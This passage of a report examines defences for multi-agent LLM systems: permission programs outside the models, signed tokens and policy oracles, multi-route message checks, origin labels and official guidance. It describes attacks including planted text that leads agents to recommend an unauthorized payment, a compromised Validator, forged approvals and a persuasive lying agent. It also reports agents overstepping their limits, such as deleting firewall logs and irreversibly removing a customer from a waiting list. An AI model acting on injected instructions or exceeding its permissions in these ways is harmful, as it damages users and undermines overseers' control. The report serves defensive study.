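Cui and colleagues also tested an attack that stopped some agents from receiving the others' messages. Accuracy fell by up to 20% with majority voting but stayed about the same with Free-MAD. This attack gives agents no false information and can even protect them from other agents' mistakes, so the result is little evidence of how Free-MAD would cope with a persuasive liar. Free-MAD's scoring counts a switch as evidence for the new answer, so each honest agent that the liar persuaded would add more points to the false answer in that round than an agent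 that had held it from the start.

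## Defences that limit what a message can cause

A filter protects a team only if it catches the hostile message. Honest agents facing the trained persuader in Ju and colleagues' study lost more than 20 points of accuracy even with the best filter. Another approach is to assume that an attacker will eventually mislead some agent, and to restrict what that agent can do. A program can check whether an action is allowed without judging whether the message that prompted it is honest.

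### A rule outside the models

In the MADBench case where five agents came to recommend an unauthorized payment, the user had only asked the team to read a file and change an address. Suppose that every operation has to go through a small program that no agent can alter. Before any agent opens a file, the program records what the task allows:

- reading the file that the user named, and
- changing the address on the user's own account.

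When an agent tries to act, the program compares the operation and its target with this list. Payments aren't on the list, so it refuses the payment of 98.70. The program never reads the agents' arguments or counts their recommendations, so it refuses whether one agent recommends the payment or all five do. It would also have stopped the attack a step earlier, when the planted text told the agents to open an old bill that the user hadn't mentioned.

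This works only if the program alone holds the account's credentials, because an orchestrator that knew the password could bypass the program. Somebody also has to finalize the list before the agents read anything an attacker could have written. Otherwise, the attacker could persuade an agent to add payments to it.

The program also has to check every request, not just the first. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with cyber security agencies from the US, UK, Canada and New Zealand, describes a hypothetical customer-support agent that gets broad access at start-up and keeps relying on that decision. When an attacker later takes over a scheduling tool connected to the agent, the old permission still gives access to customers' accounts.

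### What such a rule lets through

Rules that restrict agents' actions do not prevent wrong answers, because giving the user an answer is always allowed. Such rules would not have helped any of the debating groups that a dishonest agent persuaded to accept a false answer.

An attacker can also misuse a permitted action. In the address example, the program allows a change of address, so a misled agent could enter the attacker's address. The program could compare the new address with one the user typed. But if the address comes from the file, whoever can edit the file can choose it.

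Sometimes an agent has more access than its job requires. In another of the guidance's examples, an agent that installs software updates can write to almost any file on a company's computers. An insider asks it to apply a security update and clean up the firewall logs "while you are at it", and it deletes the logs. Narrower permissions would have prevented this, and the guidance recommends giving agents no write access to logs.

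The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) has since pointed to a real case with no attacker. An AI assistant booking gym classes removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo it. The assistant's user had not approved the removal, but the booking system evidently allowed it.

Rules that check one operation at a time also miss harmful combinations. To stop the leak in OMNI-LEAK, the program enforcing the rules would have to record that the agents had read private data and then block their email to outsiders. This would sometimes block legitimate email.

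### A test with a compromised reviewer

In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026), Safin, Zisad and colleagues tested a rule of this kind on a team with four roles. A Supervisor, an ordinary program, passed each task along a fixed sequence. A Researcher gathered information, a Validator approved or rejected the task, and an Executor carried out approved tasks on a database of 1,000 email records. The Researcher and Validator ran on Gemma 4 31B.

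With the protection switched on, the Executor made two checks before acting. It required a signed, single-use token valid for one task, and it queried a "policy oracle", a separate program that looks up whether the requested action is allowed on the requested data.

The researchers ran 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe, three times under each of two attacks. In the first, which they call memory poisoning, they replaced the Validator with a routine that approved every task and had the signing key, so it could issue valid tokens. In the second, they put a forged approval into a document that the Researcher retrieved.

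They counted how many unsafe tasks the Executor carried out, and separately how often the attack got past the Validator. They call the second measure the *Judgment Bypass Rate*:

$$\text{JBR} = \frac{\text{unsafe tasks on which the attack bypassed the Validator's review}}{\text{all unsafe tasks under attack}}$$

| Attack | Executor's checks | Judgment Bypass Rate | Unsafe tasks carried out | Safe tasks blocked |
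|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validator replaced | Off | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Validator replaced | On | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Forged approval | Off | 0% | 0% | 59.3% |
| Forged approval | On | 0% | 0% | 49.1% |

The bypass rate of 100% is true by construction, since the replaced Validator never called a model. The informative result is that no unsafe task went through even though the attacker fully controlled the Validator. The forged-approval runs didn't test the Executor's checks, because the Validator never approved an unsafe task. It treated the forgery as suspicious and also rejected about half of the safe tasks. The drop from 59.3% to 49.1% must be chance, since the Executor's checks can only block more tasks.

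Safin and colleagues then removed the two checks one at a time, in a single run of the 60 tasks with the Validator replaced. The token alone gave no protection, because an attacker with the key can sign anything. The policy oracle alone protected as well as both checks together. A signature shows who approved an action but not whether the action was allowed. The token should still stop an attacker who lacks the key, but the experiment did not test this.

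The policy in the main experiment used the same safe and unsafe labels that the researchers used for scoring, so it had the correct answers. They repeated the test with a handwritten list of allowed actions that did not use the labels, and again no unsafe task got through. The list covered only the requested action and data, yet its decisions matched the labels on all 60 tasks. So none of the unsafe tasks can have been a harmful use of an allowed action on allowed data, which such a list can't detect. The test shows that the check works once somebody has written the right rule. But the same group wrote both the tasks and the rule, so the test gives little evidence of how hard it is to write such a rule in a real company.

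A different component, the Observer, reduced the false alarms. It is one extra call to the same model, which reads the Researcher's summary and removes any claim that somebody has already approved the task. With it, the share of safe tasks blocked fell from 49.1% to 7.4%. The Validator approved 4.2% of the unsafe tasks (about 3 in 72), but the Executor's checks stopped them all.

Removing the forgery made the Validator more useful but slightly less strict, which is acceptable only if another check backs it up. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the false alarms varied a lot between runs. The forged approvals were also conspicuous, and an attacker who worded them more subtly might get them past both the Observer and the Validator.

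### Protecting messages on their way

Two of the three methods that can protect a message in transit are connection encryption, such as TLS, and end-to-end signatures. Connection encryption protects the message only between two computers, while a signature also exposes changes made by a relay. The joint guidance recommends mutual TLS between agents, in which both computers prove their identity. Signatures require somebody to create, store and regularly replace a secret key for every agent, which is difficult when several organizations run the agents.

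Lun, Kolte and colleagues (2026), in *MIRROR*, propose a method that needs no keys. It compares copies of a message that have travelled by different routes, such as relays run by different companies:

1. The sender's program computes a *digest* of the message, a short code that changes if the message does.
2. It sends the message over an odd number of routes. With five routes, three carry the message and its digest, and two carry only the digest.
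3. The receiver's program accepts the message only if more than half of all the routes deliver the same digest. A route that delivers nothing still counts towards the total, so an attacker can't win by blocking the others.
4. The program takes the message from a route whose copy matches that digest.

The digest alone doesn't prove anything, because a relay that changes the message can compute a new digest to match. The protection comes from having a majority of honest routes. Suppose there are three independent routes, an attacker has a 10% chance of altering the copy on each, and altered copies all match each other. The attacker gets a majority with probability

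$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 2.8\%$$

If all three routes pass through one relay that the attacker controls 10% of the time, the risk is 10%, the same as with a single route. Extra routes through the same few providers don't help either. If five routes are split two, two and one among three providers, any two compromised providers control at least three of them, so the risk is still 2.8%, compared with 0.9% for five independent routes. Lun and colleagues therefore advise that no single provider should carry a majority of the routes.

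In tests with five routes, the attack never succeeded when the adversary controlled one or two routes and always succeeded with three or more. This confirms that the program counts correctly, but because all five routes ran on one shared system, it doesn't show that real routes fail independently.

Comparing MIRROR with a language model that judges messages is more informative. The judge stopped nearly every attack in AutoGen and Camel, but it blocked up to 44.2% of harmless outputs in Camel and raised token use in MetaGPT to 35 times the normal level. MIRROR adds no model calls, but it sends more data, and the delay was not measured.

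Lun and colleagues also found that a team's structure was a poor predictor of its safety. In AutoGen teams without a defence, the attack changed 20.1% of answers in a chain and 83.7% in a fully connected group. He, Lin and colleagues had found the reverse with the original version of the attack. Lun and colleagues had to rebuild the attack from its description and used a different model, so either could explain the difference.

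The table compares what the three methods do.

| Method | Change between two computers | Change by a relay | False message from a compromised sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection encryption | Detects it | No protection | No protection |
| End-to-end signature | Detects it | Detects it | No protection |
| Copies over several routes | Outvotes it if most routes are honest | Outvotes it if most routes are honest | No protection |

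A compromised agent can sign a false message or send identical copies of it over every route. Lun and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and they prefer signatures wherever the keys already exist.

### Labels of origin

A program may need to know where an account number came from, as well as which agent sent it, to decide whether a payment is legitimate. A label written into the message, such as those in Claude Code, works only if the model follows it. A program can instead store the label separately from the text and check it before allowing an action. For example, it could refuse any payment to an account number that came from a web page.

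Labels that record where text came from are hard to preserve, because an agent that reads the user's request and a web page may combine them in one summary. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, a survey by Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), recommends keeping text from users, tools, other agents and outside sources distinguishable throughout a system, but says that researchers still need to test whether records of origin survive summarizing and retrieval. The paraphrased instruction in OMNI-LEAK is a reason to doubt that they do.

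A cautious program could give each summary the label of the least trusted text that went into it. This is safe, but after an agent had opened one web page, everything it wrote would count as outside text, and its teammates could no longer act on its reports when a task required the user's authority.

Labels can also limit leaks. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency suggests that government agencies keep data classifications attached to data that agents exchange. A program could then stop an agent from sending a confidential record to a teammate that lacks clearance, whatever reason the teammate gave.

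### Separating memory and tools

Teams can also limit the damage by giving each agent only the memory and tools its job requires. If the agent that reads web pages has its own memory, a planted note stays there instead of reaching every agent that consults a shared store. Jing and colleagues think dividing memory and permissions may prove more durable than filtering prompts. The joint guidance adds that credentials should expire when a job ends, so a compromised agent can't keep using them.

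Besides giving agents separate tools, a team has to restrict what one agent can pass to the next. Otherwise, one agent can still turn another into a confused deputy by tricking it into misusing its privileges, as happened in the experiment by Lupinacci and colleagues.

Suppose an agent that reads invoices may send only a supplier's number and an amount. A program can check that the supplier exists and that the amount is a number below some limit. An attacker can't fit an instruction into either field, but can still get a false amount through. The restriction also makes the team somewhat less useful, because the agent can't explain that an invoice looks odd. If the designer adds a comment field, an attacker can use it to send instructions.

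### What official guidance recommends

OWASP (2025), an open community that publishes security guidance, lists cascading failures and insecure communication between agents among the ten main risks for agent systems. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 risks in agentic AI* describes the communication risk as forged, intercepted or manipulated messages that get through because of weak authentication or integrity checks.

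OWASP's 2026 list of security risks for language-model applications in general ranks prompt injection first and excessive agency third, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Excessive agency means giving a system more tools or permissions than its job needs. In September, OWASP (2026) also announced an Agent Control Standard for securing agents.

The joint guidance is closest to the approach described here. It recommends that a central program decide on every request, that agents have as few permissions as possible, and that a person approve high-impact actions. The system's designers or operators, not the agents, should decide which actions need this approval.

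Its recommendation that several agents approve moderately risky actions is weaker. Such approval would not have stopped the payment in the MADBench case unless the agents had decided separately. Even then, the same document might deceive all the agents if they were built on the same model.

These controls also depend on who runs the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems under one organization, systems that several organizations run under agreed rules, and open environments with no common authority. A company can put a policy program in front of all its own tools, but it can't make a stranger's agent sign messages or keep labels intact. *When AI agents interact* (Solomon, 2026) advises companies whose agents deal with anonymous agents to assume they may be attacked and to limit what their own agents can access.

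### The cost of restrictions and signs of adoption

In the experiment by Safin and colleagues, the handwritten policy blocked no safe tasks when the Validator had been replaced, but the people who wrote it already knew the 60 tasks. In open-ended work, nobody can list every action an agent will need, and each omission stops a legitimate job until somebody changes the rule. This makes it tempting to grant broad access from the start. In one example from the joint guidance, an organization does this "to reduce friction", and an attacker who takes over a minor tool can then change contracts and approve payments.

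The six agencies accept a large loss of usefulness. They advise organizations to put "risk containment over efficiency gains" and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Many organizations already use agents for more than that. Reid and colleagues report that companies use them to answer customers and to write code for production systems.

Some products enforce limits outside the model, such as Claude Code's permission checks and the address check in Google's database tool. Jing and colleagues also see a wider move in industry towards separating the model from the tools that carry out its decisions. But Lun and colleagues say that AutoGen, Camel and MetaGPT, three of the frameworks researchers test most often, still largely treat messages between agents as trustworthy. OWASP's AI security project now has more than 30,000 members, which is a sign of interest in the problem but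 not a measure of how many working teams use such checks.
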